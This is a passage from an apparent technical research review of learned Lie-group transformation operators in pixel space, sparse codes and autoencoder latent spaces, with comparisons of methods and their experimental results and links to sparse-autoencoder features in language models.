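T = T₁(μ₁, σ₁) T₂(μ₂, σ₂) … 

Culpepper and Olshausen had suggested a product of exponentials as future work, thinking it might describe combinations of shifts and rotations more compactly than a sum inside one exponential. With a product, the coefficients form a list of movements to carry out in order. But a product also allows redundant movements, such as one operator moving the image five units forward and a later one moving it four units back.

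Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues therefore penalise the distance the image travels. As an operator acts on x, the image moves at speed ‖A exp(τA)x‖, where τ runs from 0 to μ. The distance is this speed added up along the path. They could not find an exact formula for it, so they use the speed at the halfway point:

distance ≈ |μ| · ‖A exp(½μA)x‖

This is exact for a pure rotation because the speed is constant. For an operator that doubles the length of x, it gives 0.98 times the original length, while the true distance equals the original length.

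The penalty adds up the distances for all the operators. Suppose two operators can take an image to its target in two perpendicular steps of length 1, and a third can take it straight there. The penalty is 2 for the two steps and 1.41 for the direct route, so minimising it favours the single operator. The five-forward, four-back route has a penalty of 9 instead of 1. Like the L1 penalty on coefficients, this penalty favours explanations that use few operators, but unlike L1 it stays the same if the matrices grow and the coefficients shrink to match.

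The penalty does not prevent duplicate operators. If two operators are identical, the penalty is the same whether a movement is split between them or assigned to one. Duplicates are a practical problem in related methods. The learning objective in *AtlasD* (2025), a method for finding symmetries that hold only locally, often produced them, and the usual penalty on similar generators gave different results from run to run.

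### Tests on patches and video

The first test checked the search alone. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took 1,000 patches of 11 × 11 pixels from BBC wildlife films and changed each one in six ways at once: shifts of up to 5 pixels in both directions, rotation by up to 180 degrees, horizontal and vertical scaling by up to 50%, and a horizontal skew of up to 50%. They gave the algorithm the correct operators, written by hand, so it only had to find the amount of each change.

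For 85% of the patches, the reconstruction had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 25 decibels, which means a typical error below about 6% of the full brightness range. Smoothing clearly increased the share of coefficients that came within 1% of the true value. The search was hard because six large changes were mixed together, but these results do not show that the algorithm could have learned the six operators from the same data.

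Another test used easier data, in which the patches were either only shifted or only rotated. The algorithm learned matrices from each type of data that measure how brightness changes in the direction of motion, as the true generators do. The shifts and rotations were as large as those in the first test, far beyond the range where the first-order approximation holds.

They then trained on consecutive frames of natural video, for which the correct operators are unknown. Their largest set had 15 operators, all starting from random values. Some learned to shift the whole patch, others to change its brightness or contrast, and others to combine these changes in one part of the patch. None of these transformations were built into the model, so their appearance is good evidence that the method can find real regularities. Several other operators had no clear interpretation. They may describe something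 real that is hard to see in a picture of a matrix, or they may just absorb leftover error.

Finally, they compared their models with motion compensation, the standard technique in video compression, which predicts each block of a frame by copying the best-matching block from the previous frame. On 1,000 pairs of patches, continuous shifts with smoothing did substantially better than copying at quarter-pixel precision. Adding learned operators improved reconstruction further, and average error fell steadily as the models became more complex.

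Some of that improvement is expected, because motion compensation fits two numbers per block, while the 15-operator model fits 30, a μ and a σ for each operator, to match 81 pixels. The fit also uses the second frame, so the test measures how well the model can describe a change, which is easier than predicting one. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation of compression would have to count the space needed to store the coefficients, which they did in a separate paper.

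### What the method gives up

Some matrices have too few eigenvectors to fill U. The generator [[0, 1], [0, 0]] moves the point (a, b) to (a + tb, b), sliding it sideways in proportion to its height. Its only eigenvectors lie along the horizontal axis, so U would have no inverse. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues give the example of an image that slides out of frame and loses content at the edge. Their method cannot represent this, but it can represent a shift that wraps around to the other side.

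They do not expect this to matter much, because matrices without enough eigenvectors are infinitely rare, and a tiny change to any of them gives one that has enough. But replacing the lower-left zero in the example with 0.0001 produces two eigenvectors only about one degree apart, and inverting U can then magnify errors a hundredfold. *Stable Matrix Parametrizations and Structured Adjoints for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (Monti, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) replaces Λ with small real blocks that cover some of the missing matrices, and adds a penalty that keeps the change of basis easy to invert. The method still leaves out the more extreme cases.

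The fixed order of operators causes a different problem, because the inverse of a transformation can lie outside the model, and so can the result of applying two transformations in a row. Suppose the model always stretches a picture horizontally and then turns it. To undo a doubling of the width followed by a quarter turn, we would turn the picture back and then halve its width, but the model can't apply the steps in that order. If it stretched first, it would have to halve the height of the turned picture, and it has no vertical stretch.

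Each operator still generates a group on its own, and all of them together generate one if they commute. For most choices of operators, however, the set of products in a fixed order is not a Lie group, as Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out. Reversing the signs of the coefficients therefore does not in general take the second image back to the first, and adding the coefficients for two successive changes does not in general give the coefficients for the whole change.

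*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) restores the group by allowing products of any length and order, so that inverses and combinations of its elements are also in the group. A model of image pairs built this way would have to search for the order of the movements as well as their amounts.

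## Combining a sparse dictionary with learned transformations

So far the operators have acted on raw pixel values, with no description of what the picture shows. Sparse coding describes the patterns in a picture, through the code α in x = Φα, but not how they move. When a handwritten 7 shifts two pixels to the right, different coefficients become active, and nothing in the two codes indicates that they represent the same digit in different positions.

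To get both, a model can apply the operator to the picture that the code describes, or to the code itself:

| Where the operator acts | Model |
|---|---|
| Raw signal | x₁ = exp(A)x₀ |
| Decoded picture | x = T(s)Φα |
| Coefficients | x = Φ exp(A)α |

Here T(s) is a transformation by the amounts s.

In Culpepper and Olshausen's model, which acts on the raw signal, only the transformation coefficients c are sparse. *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds* (2021) keeps that arrangement in a latent space and compares operators trained with sparse and dense coefficients. The dense version fitted pairs of points more closely, with an average error of 0.00028 against 0.00102. The sparse version produced better images when extrapolating, and its individual operators made more meaningful changes. These advantages are a good reason to make c sparse, but they don't show whether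 the points themselves have a sparse code α.

If Φ is square and invertible, transforming the image and transforming the code are equivalent, because Φ exp(A)α = exp(ΦAΦ⁻¹)Φα. Dictionaries usually contain more patterns than the signal has dimensions, but as long as those patterns span the whole space, any operator B on images still has a counterpart on codes, A = Φ⁺BΦ, where Φ⁺ is a matrix with ΦΦ⁺ = I. This A will usually turn a sparse code into a dense one, so the two models differ mainly in whether the code can stay sparse as it is transformed.

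### Breaking a transformation into plane rotations

Moving the decoded picture requires a T(s) that is easy to compute and learn. In *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, Cohen and Welling get one by narrowing the choice. They consider only transformations that commute, that preserve the length of the vector, and that form a compact group, which here means that the amounts behave like angles and come back to zero after a full turn. Every such family has the form

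T(s) = W R(s) Wᵀ

The columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors, grouped in pairs, and each pair spans a plane. Multiplying the image by Wᵀ gives its two coordinates in each plane, R(s) rotates plane j by the angle ωⱼs, and multiplying by W reconstructs the image. The weekday generator VJVᵀ from the start of this report is the single-plane case.

Commuting matrices share their eigenvectors, and the complex eigenvalues of a real rotation come in pairs, and each pair describes one real plane. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also used eigenvectors, but had to invert the matrix U that holds them. The inverse of W is Wᵀ, so inverting it takes no computation and can't magnify errors.

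For a row of 20 pixels that wraps around, the planes are the waves of the previous sections. If s goes from 0 to 360 degrees as the row shifts all the way round, the 20-pixel wave has ω = 1 and the 4-pixel wave, which turns five times as fast, has ω = 5. Cohen and Welling show that the discrete Fourier transform, the standard way to split a signal into waves, is the special case in which W contains sines and cosines.

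The frequencies ω must be whole numbers so that all the planes return to their starting points together. With frequencies 1 and 2π, for instance, the two angles never repeat as a pair, and some choice of s brings them arbitrarily close to any combination. The single amount s would then barely constrain the rotations in the two planes.

Rotating a plane does not change a point's distance from its centre, so the distances in all the planes describe the image regardless of how far it has moved. The angles contain the remaining information, including how the waves line up with one another. This alignment can be recovered from differences between the angles, but Cohen and Welling warn that the angle is unreliable in any plane where the image is weak.

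This form also helps with the local minima of the previous section. Given two images, the probability of each amount s, if all amounts were equally likely beforehand, is proportional to

exp(Σⱼ κⱼ cos(ωⱼs − θⱼ))

where θⱼ is the angle between the two images in plane j, and κⱼ is the product of their lengths in that plane divided by the variance of the noise. Consider again the texture of a coarse and a fine wave that shifts 3 pixels, where a search from zero stopped at −0.9 pixels. With κ = 10 for both waves, the formula gives a peak at 3 pixels and another near −0.9 that is more than 800 times lower. A search follows only the slope at its current point, while the formula gives the whole curve at once. When an image has rotational symmetry, several peaks may be equally high, and a single best estimate would hide this.

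Cohen and Welling trained on 250,000 pairs of random 16 × 16 patches, with the second patch in each pair rotated by any angle up to a full turn. The learned planes were clean, and the frequencies were right except for a few that came out as zero. They tested the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after rotating each digit by a random angle. To classify a digit, they found the training digit whose orbit was closest to its own. This was about as accurate as comparing the pixels of unrotated digits, so the model had removed almost all the variation due to rotation.

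However, the training pairs must show the same content before and after the change, and the model learns no patterns. In *Biological Learning of Irreducible Representations of Commuting Transformations* (2022), Genkin, Lipshutz and colleagues start from the same decomposition to ask how the brain might learn to detect motion.

### Learning shapes and movements from single images

Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Images with Lie Group Transformations and Sparse Coding*, put a sparse dictionary behind Cohen and Welling's operator:

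x = W R(s) Wᵀ Φα + noise

The method is called Lie Group Sparse Coding. The coefficients α are non-negative and mostly near zero. There can be several amounts s₁, s₂ and so on, with every value equally likely. The frequencies are whole numbers fixed in advance, starting from the lowest, so the algorithm learns only W and Φ. It trains on single images rather than pairs, and both the shape and the movement in each image are unknown.

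A model can learn a movement from still pictures. Suppose the data contain thousands of copies of a 7 in different places, and the dictionary has room for only one pattern per digit. Without an operator, that pattern can only be a blur of all the positions, but an operator lets the model reconstruct every copy from one sharp 7 and a shift. The small dictionary and the sparsity penalty make this the best explanation of the data. The position of the stored 7 is arbitrary, because moving all the patterns by some amount and subtracting that amount from every shift s leaves the fit unchanged.

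For each batch of images, the algorithm finds a single best estimate of α, as Olshausen and Field did, and then updates Φ and W slightly. For s, it averages over the whole probability distribution. Chau and colleagues also tried using a single best estimate of s, found by gradient descent, but Φ and W converged less well. They suggest this is because the distribution has many peaks early in training, so one value represents it badly and gradient descent easily gets stuck on the wrong peak.

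The averaging also works much like the blur that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced. If the distribution over s is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of a rotation with frequency ω is the rotation at the mean of s multiplied by exp(−½ω²σ²), which is exactly their blurring factor. While it is uncertain how far a picture has moved, fine detail hardly affects the fit, but its effect grows as the distribution narrows. The distribution determines the blur, so there is no need to set it or search for it separately.

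The method requires summing over a grid of values of s. Chau and colleagues used 50 values for each amount, which makes 2,500 combinations for two amounts but more than 15 billion for six. They name this as one of the method's two main limits. They also report that a simplified gradient they found by chance worked better than the exact one, though they have no theory of why.

They first tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. They took one MNIST image of each digit and made 6,000 versions of it, either by shifting it up to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically, or by rotating it up to 75 degrees either way and shrinking it to as little as half its size. Then they trained on MNIST itself. Chau and colleagues compared the signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions with that of sparse coding alone, using the same dictionary size and sparsity penalty for both methods:

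| Data | Patterns in dictionary | With transformation | Sparse coding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digits | 10 | 28.5 | 2.2 |
| Rotated and scaled digits | 10 | 20.5 | 2.6 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| MNIST | 100 | 16.7 | 15.3 |

On the artificial data, every learned pattern was one of the ten digits, and the code for an image had essentially one active coefficient. The large gap in the first two rows is expected because the data consist of ten shapes and two kinds of movement, which exactly matches the model's assumptions, while sparse coding alone must represent 60,000 different pictures with ten fixed patterns. These tests show that the algorithm can find the right answer from single images, which was not obvious beforehand.

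The MNIST results are a better guide to realistic data, and the advantage there is much smaller. With 100 patterns, sparse coding can store several slants and widths of each digit, and the operator adds little. Those runs also used a weaker sparsity penalty. The operator adds only two numbers to each image's code, but W has about 200,000 entries, compared with 78,400 in a dictionary of 100 patterns. A fairer comparison might give sparse coding a larger dictionary.

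More impressively, the learned operator could rotate a digit through the full 360 degrees, although the training digits never turned by more than 75. The model's whole-number frequencies make every transformation return to its start after a full cycle. This is true of rotation but not of scaling, because a picture that keeps shrinking never returns to its original size, so the model can only approximate scaling over a limited range. Each of the two learned amounts also mixed a little rotation with a little scaling. As Chau and colleagues point out, this does not harm the reconstructions, but it means that s₁ cannot be read as the angle. The model also cannot represent transformations that do not commute, such as rotations combined with shifts, or that do not preserve length, such as changes in contrast.

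On MNIST with ten patterns, the model learned horizontal stretching and slanting, together with every digit except 1. A separate pattern for the 1 was unnecessary because a 0 squeezed far enough from the sides looks like a 1. When Chau and colleagues gave large stretches a lower prior probability, a pattern for the 1 could appear.

So an assumption about s, and not only the data, determined whether the 1 was a separate shape or a 0 that had moved. The same choice arises for a language model's activations. One could describe "Tuesday" as a separate feature or as a general weekday feature moved to a certain position, and both descriptions might reconstruct the activations equally well.

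### One transformation for each pattern

Lie Group Sparse Coding applies the same movement to the whole picture, so it cannot describe two objects that move in different directions. Gklezakos and Rao (2017), in *Transformational Sparse Coding*, give each pattern its own amounts:

x = Σₖ αₖ T(sₖ)φₖ

where φₖ is column k of the dictionary. Here T(s) is the exponential of a weighted sum of six generators, the same kinds of shift, rotation, scaling and stretching that Miao and Rao tried to recover. Gklezakos and Rao write these generators by hand and learn only the patterns and the amounts, so the method would need known generators before one could use it on activation vectors.

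This model is too hard to fit as it stands. With separate transformation amounts for every pattern in every image, the error has many shallow minima, and the search tends to stop at small movements. Gklezakos and Rao therefore use the same amounts for all images. Each root pattern gets several transformed copies, or leaves, and the algorithm learns from the whole dataset how far each leaf lies from its root. Averaging the error over 2,000 patches smooths its surface enough for the search to reach larger movements. The algorithm then describes each image by ordinary sparse coding on the leaves, so an image can use only the leaves' fixed positions instead of having continuous amounts of its own.

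On 10 × 10 patches of natural images, a model with eight roots and eight leaves per root had 1,176 free parameters, compared with 6,336 for an ordinary dictionary of 64 patterns. Its squared error was higher, at 1.89 against 1.72, and its codes were slightly less sparse. Across all eight settings Gklezakos and Rao tried, the number of parameters fell by a factor of 5 to 15, while the error rose by 6% to 25%. Many patterns in a sparse dictionary therefore seem to be roughly moved copies of one another. This is relevant to sparse autoencoders, whose features can cover a curve piece by piece, because a tree of this kind, unlike an ordinary dictionary, records which features belong to the same curve and how far apart they are.

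An older family of methods, the bilinear models, gives the shape one list of numbers a and the transformation another list b, and combines them as

x = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼpᵢⱼ

where each pᵢⱼ is a learned picture of shape i under transformation j. Ten shapes and twenty transformations take 200 pictures, and an eleventh shape takes twenty more. For this reason, as Chau and colleagues explain, what such a model learns about a transformation does not easily carry over to new shapes. Other bilinear models did learn an operator, but only for small movements. Lie Group Sparse Coding is itself bilinear in α and the entries of R(s). The difference is that those entries must be sines and cosines of the same few amounts, so every choice of s is a real movement, whereas an arbitrary b could also fade the picture or superimpose two positions.

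### Moving the coefficients

At the end of their paper, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggest learning a sparse dictionary first and then modelling how its coefficients change over a video. The operator would then act on the coefficients, as in x = Φ exp(A)α.

Some later work comes close to this. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (2018) treats the learned dictionary elements as samples from a smooth surface and multiplies the sparse code α by a matrix P, chosen so that Pα moves steadily in a nearly straight line as a video plays. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) illustrates the method with two intertwined spirals. The dictionary elements lie along the spirals, and the projection gives similar values to neighbouring elements. The method thus recovers which elements are close together on the curve, but the motion it aims for adds a fixed vector, dx/dt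 = v, rather than applying a generator to the code. In *Dynamic predictive coding*, Jiang and Rao (2024) trained a two-level network on natural videos. The higher level mixes learned dynamics to account for how the lower level changes over time.

Putting exp(tA) directly on a sparse code runs into a difficulty when the coefficients cannot be negative. Suppose A keeps every non-negative code non-negative, whether t is positive or negative. Start with a code in which only coefficient j is active, with the value 1. After a very small t, any other coefficient i has the value

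tAᵢⱼ + terms in t² and higher

This can be non-negative for small positive t only if Aᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and for small negative t only if Aᵢⱼ ≤ 0. So Aᵢⱼ = 0 for every pair of different coefficients, which means A is diagonal. Its exponential then multiplies each coefficient by a positive number, so it can make Monday stronger or weaker but can't turn Monday into Tuesday.

Suppose, for example, that seven coefficients stand for the seven weekdays and that exactly one of them is active at a time. The matrix that moves every day to the next keeps all codes non-negative, and so does its inverse. There is also a generator that reaches this matrix at t = 1. It has the form that Cohen and Welling describe, with three planes that turn at one, two and three sevenths of a full turn per day, and one direction that stays fixed. But halfway there, the code looks like this:

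| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t = ½ | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.23 | 0.16 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| t = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full step is valid, but every path to it passes through codes with negative values. A ReLU would set the three negative values to zero, and the result would no longer match the exponential.

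A may only need to handle the non-negative codes that occur in practice, which leaves some room. For example, the three coefficients 1 + cos θ, 1 + cos(θ − 120°) and 1 + cos(θ + 120°) follow a rotation and never become negative. But they are not sparse, since at most one of them is zero at any moment, and only for an instant. No generator can keep a coefficient at zero for only part of an orbit, because each entry of exp(tA)α is a sum of exponentials, sines and cosines, possibly multiplied by powers of t, and such a function cannot be zero over an interval of t without being zero everywhere.

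By contrast, each SAE feature on a curve is active over its own stretch and exactly zero elsewhere, like the ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found for the character count. A single linear generator acting on the feature coefficients therefore cannot move the code along the curve, even if the coefficients are allowed to be negative. This limit comes from how the SAE represents the curve, so a generator might still move the activations themselves.

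If the movement only has to go forwards, the off-diagonal entries of A can be positive. Activity can then flow from Monday to Tuesday and on to Wednesday, but it spreads out on the way. At a rate of one day per unit of t, 37% of the activity is still on Monday at t = 1, 37% is on Tuesday, and 18% has reached Wednesday. Running the movement backwards produces negative values for most codes.

The code could avoid this problem by giving each feature a pair of signed coefficients, one for the cosine and one for the sine of its position, which the generator would rotate. Together the two numbers give the feature's strength and its position on the circle. The code can still be sparse if most pairs are zero. An ordinary ReLU SAE does not produce such pairs, and splitting each signed number into a positive and a negative part doesn't help, because the rotation is not linear in those parts.

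With an existing SAE, one could use generators that only work locally. If the decoder directions for Monday and Tuesday are 51.43 degrees apart on a circle, then a point at an angle θ past Monday has the coefficients sin(51.43° − θ)/sin 51.43° for Monday and sin θ/sin 51.43° for Tuesday. Between the two days both coefficients are non-negative, and a 2 × 2 generator moves them exactly. Just past Tuesday the Monday coefficient would turn negative, so the model has to switch to a generator for Tuesday and Wednesday. The model therefore needs a separate matrix for each arc and a way to decide when to switch, which gives up the main advantage of a generator, a single rule that works everywhere on the circle.

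Applying the transformation after decoding keeps the single rule. The SAE's decoder turns the seven coefficients back into a point on the circle, the rotation J moves that point, and the encoder can compute a new code from the result. Half a day after Monday, the code can be 0.55 for Monday, 0.55 for Tuesday and zero for the other five days, so no coefficient is negative. The encoder's non-linear step lets features switch on and off as the point moves, which no matrix exponential acting on the coefficients could do.

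An SAE does not reconstruct its input perfectly, so applying the operator only to the decoded vector would lose whatever the SAE missed. A simpler approach is to apply the operator to the original activation and use the SAE only to read the result. The operator then acts in the network's own latent space, and how well it works depends on whether the activations lie on curves that a linear generator can follow. If the network is still being trained, the training can encourage activations to lie on such curves.

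## Transport operators in the latent spaces of neural networks

One reason to move the operators from pixels into a latent space is that it makes them smaller. A generator for 64 × 64-pixel images has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. An autoencoder network compresses each input x into a short code z = f(x) and then reconstructs x from z. If z has 32 numbers, a generator that acts on z has only 1,024 entries.

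Some movements follow no linear rule in the measured coordinates but do follow one in other coordinates. One example is dots on a glass cylinder that turns about its vertical axis while we watch from the side. When a dot at the front moves right, a dot directly behind it moves left, but both appear at the same place in the picture, so the two picture coordinates don't determine a dot's velocity. If we add depth as a third coordinate, a 3 × 3 generator of rotation gives every dot the correct velocity.

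In *Learning Internal Representations of 3D Transformations from 2D Projected Inputs*, Connor, Olshausen and Rozell (2023) learned such generators from the flat views alone. They assumed that the dots turned at a constant speed, searched for the depths and the transformation coefficients together, and then adjusted the generators. Three operators initialized at random looked roughly like rotations after about 200 steps. They told the algorithm which dots matched from one frame to the next. The search needed several random restarts because the error has local minima here too.

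The flat view does not determine the direction of the turn, because reversing all the depths and turning the cylinder the other way gives the same pictures. The model inferred clockwise motion 50.04% of the time, and people in an older experiment got the direction wrong 50.3% of the time. Any unbiased method would give a rate near one half, so this match is weak evidence that the brain uses such operators.

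In that model, the researchers knew which coordinate was missing. An autoencoder has to find its own coordinates, and its encoder can bend a movement as easily as straighten it. Turning a picture is a linear operation on its pixels, apart from effects at the edges. For the turn to be linear in the codes as well, the encoder must satisfy

f(R_θ x) = exp(θA) f(x)

for every picture x and every angle θ, where R_θ turns the picture by θ. An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs very well without satisfying this condition.

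### The manifold autoencoder

Starting in 2019, Christopher Rozell's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on training the two parts to fit each other. In *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space*, Connor and Rozell (2019) called their model a manifold autoencoder and trained it in three phases.

They began by training the autoencoder on reconstruction alone. Next they froze its weights, encoded pairs of related inputs, and learned operators on the pairs of codes with Culpepper and Olshausen's objective. Operators that the pairs did not need shrank, as they do in pixel space, and Connor and Rozell dropped the small ones. In the last phase, which they called fine-tuning, they went on updating the operators but also changed the network's weights to reduce

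‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² + ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + λE

where x̂₀ and x̂₁ are the reconstructions of the two inputs, E is the operators' objective for the pair of codes, and λ is its weight.

The λE term changes the encoder so that its codes suit the operators. If it were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving every input the same code, since no movement would then be needed. The reconstruction terms prevent this, because the decoder could not rebuild different images from the same code.

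The simplest test used points on two concentric circles, converted into 20-dimensional vectors. The autoencoder compressed these back into two-dimensional codes, and each training pair consisted of a code and one of its 20 nearest neighbours. Only one of the four candidate operators kept a meaningful size, and it was a rotation. After fine-tuning, the codes lay on rounder circles.

### The manifold offset distance

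Operators that describe how a point can move also provide a test of whether two points lie on the same curve. Connor and Rozell search for the coefficients c* that best carry z₀ to z₁ and measure how far the result still is from its target:

d(z₀, z₁) = ‖z₁ − exp(Σₘ c*ₘΨₘ)z₀‖²

They call this the manifold offset distance. Suppose the two circles have the same center and radii 1 and 2. Opposite points on the small circle are 2 apart, but each is only 1 away from the nearest point on the large circle, so ordinary distance groups points from different circles together. With an exact rotation operator and a successful search, the offset distance is 0 for any two points on the same circle and 1 for any two points on different circles.

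In Connor and Rozell's experiment, ordinary distance was no better than chance for telling whether two points lay on the same circle. The offset distance was much better, and it improved as fine-tuning went on.

The offset distance is useful only if the dictionary of operators is limited. With a second operator for uniform scaling, the model could carry any nonzero point to any other, and every offset distance could be zero. A small offset is therefore evidence that two points share a curve only if the operators could have failed to reach the second point.

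### Rotated digits and walking

For a harder test, Connor and Rozell used handwritten digits from MNIST. Each training pair consisted of an image and the same image rotated by another 6 degrees, with starting angles covering the whole circle. One operator grew far larger than the rest, so they kept only that one for fine-tuning.

They then encoded two copies of a digit rotated one degree apart, estimated the coefficient between the two codes, and decoded images along the operator's path from there. Before fine-tuning, the digit rotated about 45 degrees before its appearance changed significantly, while after fine-tuning it rotated the full 360 degrees with only small changes. Following a straight line through the two codes instead rotated the digit a little and then turned it into a different shape.

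An operator can fit every training pair closely and still fail over a full turn. If it makes the code 1% too long at each 6-degree step, the code will be 1.8 times its correct length after the 60 steps of a full turn. The training pairs cover only single steps, so a small error on them does not show that the orbit closes.

The latent space therefore did not support the whole group of rotations until the researchers fine-tuned it. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new codes, because fine-tuning also ran for 7,800 steps, compared with 2,250 steps of operator training in the frozen space, and dropped the penalties on the operators and coefficients. Longer training without those penalties might have improved the operator in the frozen space too.

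The full turns were also judged by eye on a few examples, but Connor and Rozell ran a quantitative classification test as well. They took one upright image of each digit, rotated it, and assigned each rotated image to the upright one with the smallest offset distance. In 50 trials after fine-tuning, this worked very well at all angles, whereas the offset distance before fine-tuning and ordinary distance both did poorly at large angles. Because the rotated images were made from the upright ones, the test does not show whether the method would recognise a rotated 4 in someone else's handwriting.

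The other experiment used motion-capture recordings of one person walking. Connor and Rozell compressed 50 measurements of the body's joints to five numbers and trained on pairs of frames five frames apart. Three of ten operators remained, and each produced a complete walking cycle without fine-tuning. When they extrapolated from two nearby frames, the predicted movement matched the recording for several cycles, and most of the error came from a slightly wrong walking speed. Extrapolating in a straight line matched only the first few frames.

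So a frozen latent space sometimes supports a closed movement. The two experiments differ in their data, their networks and the number of operators, so they do not show why only one of the spaces needed fine-tuning. A researcher who fits operators to a finished language model works with a frozen space and has to check how far the operators remain accurate.

The three walking operators differed in speed and posture. One gave faster steps with more sideways rocking, and another shorter steps with the body leaning forward. The model also tended to use them together, the kind of overlap that Ancelin and colleagues later criticised. Compression made the operators smaller, but here it did not make them easier to interpret. When Connor and Rozell trained operators directly on the 50 measurements, they got more distinct movements, including one that kicked the left foot backward and one that leaned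 the body from side to side.

### Operators as a probability distribution

An ordinary autoencoder does not specify which codes are likely. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does, through a distribution called the prior, and it replaces each input's single code with a distribution of possible codes, called the posterior. The usual prior is a Gaussian centered at the origin. Training pulls all the codes toward this prior, which is a poor fit for codes that form a ring. When Connor and Rozell trained an ordinary VAE on the two circles, it mixed them together.

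Connor, Canal and Rozell (2020), in *Variational Autoencoder with Learned Latent Structure*, built both distributions out of transport operators. Their model is known as VAELLS. To draw a code from the posterior for an input x, it picks random coefficients, most of them near zero, moves the input's code by that amount, and adds a little noise:

z = exp(Σₘ cₘΨₘ) f(x) + γε

For the prior, the model keeps a set of example inputs a₁, …, a_K, called anchor points, and averages the same distribution over them:

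p(z) = (1/K) Σᵢ q(z | aᵢ)

A code is therefore likely if small movements from at least one anchor lead to it. Training reduces the reconstruction error and brings the posterior of each input closer to the prior, while a penalty keeps the operators from growing.

VAELLS trains on single inputs rather than pairs. But for each sampled code, it must search for the coefficients that map the input's own code to that sample, then repeat the search for every anchor. With eight anchors per class, that makes nine searches per sample.

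Connor and colleagues first tested it on a flat spiral, called a swiss roll, again mapped to 20-dimensional vectors. With four anchors and one operator, the codes formed a clear spiral, and the operator's orbit followed it. The usual swiss roll widens by a fixed amount per turn, whereas a spiral orbit of a generator in two dimensions widens by a fixed factor per turn. For an exact fit, the encoder has to change the spacing of the turns, which no operator in the original coordinates could do.

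VAELLS kept the two concentric circles apart, while three other VAEs merged them. However, VAELLS used labels to compare each point only with anchors on its own circle, so part of the separation came from the labels.

For rotated digits, the researchers used rotated copies of each training image as anchors. By visual inspection, the learned operator could then rotate a digit about 180 degrees before its identity changed. That is half the range of the fine-tuned manifold autoencoder, though the two models differed in network and training.

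On ordinary MNIST digits, Connor and colleagues varied the number of operators while keeping eight anchors per class:

| Operators | Estimated log-likelihood | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4,026,000 | 0.0315 |
| 4 | −1,169,000 | 0.0232 |
| 8 | −732 | 0.0244 |

The log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model assigns to the images, rose greatly because a larger dictionary can reach the sampled codes from the anchors more accurately. But the reconstruction error hardly changed between four and eight operators. Good reconstructions are therefore poor evidence that the operators fit the codes, because a decoder can produce equally good images when they don't.

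Anchors need to be chosen as carefully as pairs, because they barely moved during training and their starting positions therefore mattered. Connor's doctoral thesis, *Structured Learning with Manifold Representations of Natural Data Variations* (2021), includes both failed and successful runs with different numbers and positions of anchors.

### What the pairs vary

The objective for pairs measures only the error between z₁ and the moved z₀, so the operators learn whatever differs between the two. If every pair shows the same digit at two angles, an operator for rotation reduces the error. An operator for stroke thickness does not, so the penalty on its size shrinks it toward zero, no matter how much thickness varies across the dataset.

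Researchers can generate pairs of rotated digits, and a recording of someone walking supplies pairs of successive frames, but a collection of face photographs has no such ready-made pairs. Two random pictures from the same class may differ in too many ways for a smooth movement to connect them. Nearest neighbours by pixels or autoencoder codes may be similar in ways that matter little to a viewer.

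In *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, Connor, Fallah and Rozell chose pairs of images using a separate classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They paired each image with one drawn at random from the five whose features, taken from just before the classifier's final layer, were nearest to its own. This required no labels for the transformations, but the classifier had learned from labels, and its features determined which differences the pairs contained.

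In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one of the nearest neighbours of a bald man's photograph showed a different bald man. Because a pair of neighbours can show two people, the operators learned to change hair colour, skin paleness, a smile, or sunglasses and a beard. A separate facial-attribute classifier confirmed several of these changes. "Identity" in the paper's title therefore means the class of a picture, such as the digit 3, not a particular person.

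The choice of pairs also affected how far an operator could move a code before it left the region where the decoder works. The real part of an eigenvalue describes growth or decay, so unless it is zero, the code grows without limit in one of the two directions of movement. The closer the real part is to zero, the longer the code stays in that region.

Connor, Fallah and Rozell trained two sets of 16 operators on MNIST, one on pairs of latent-space neighbours and the other on pairs of neighbours chosen with a classifier. With one exception, the operators trained on latent-space neighbours had eigenvalues with larger real parts than the operators trained on the classifier's pairs, and several sent the codes toward infinity. Most operators trained on the classifier's pairs moved the codes in nearly closed loops. Both sets used the same images, so whether a learned movement was a loop depended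 partly on how the pairs were chosen.

Sparse coefficients also helped. On the face photographs, the median of the operators' largest growth rates, adjusted for typical coefficient size, was about a third of the value for dense coefficients. This helps explain why the sparse model produced better pictures when extrapolating.

### Where an operator applies

Sharing operators between classes reduces the number needed, but a transformation that is natural for one class can make an example of another look like a different class. One of the MNIST operators deepened the curve at the bottom of a digit. This is a natural variation for a 3, a 5 or a 6, but it made a 1 look like an 8.

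*Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds* therefore adds a network, the coefficient encoder, that takes a code z and returns a scale for each operator. A large scale means that the operator can move this code a long way, and a small scale means that it should hardly move it. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

D(y ‖ r(ẑ)) + D(q(c | z) ‖ p(c))

Here ẑ is the code after a random movement drawn with these scales, r(ẑ) is a classifier's output for it, y is the correct label, and D measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term penalises movements that change the class. It would be smallest if nothing moved, so the second term pulls the scales toward a fixed positive value.

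To measure the effect, Connor, Fallah and Rozell trained a small classifier on only ten images of each digit and varied those images at random during training:

| Variation applied to the training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.49% |
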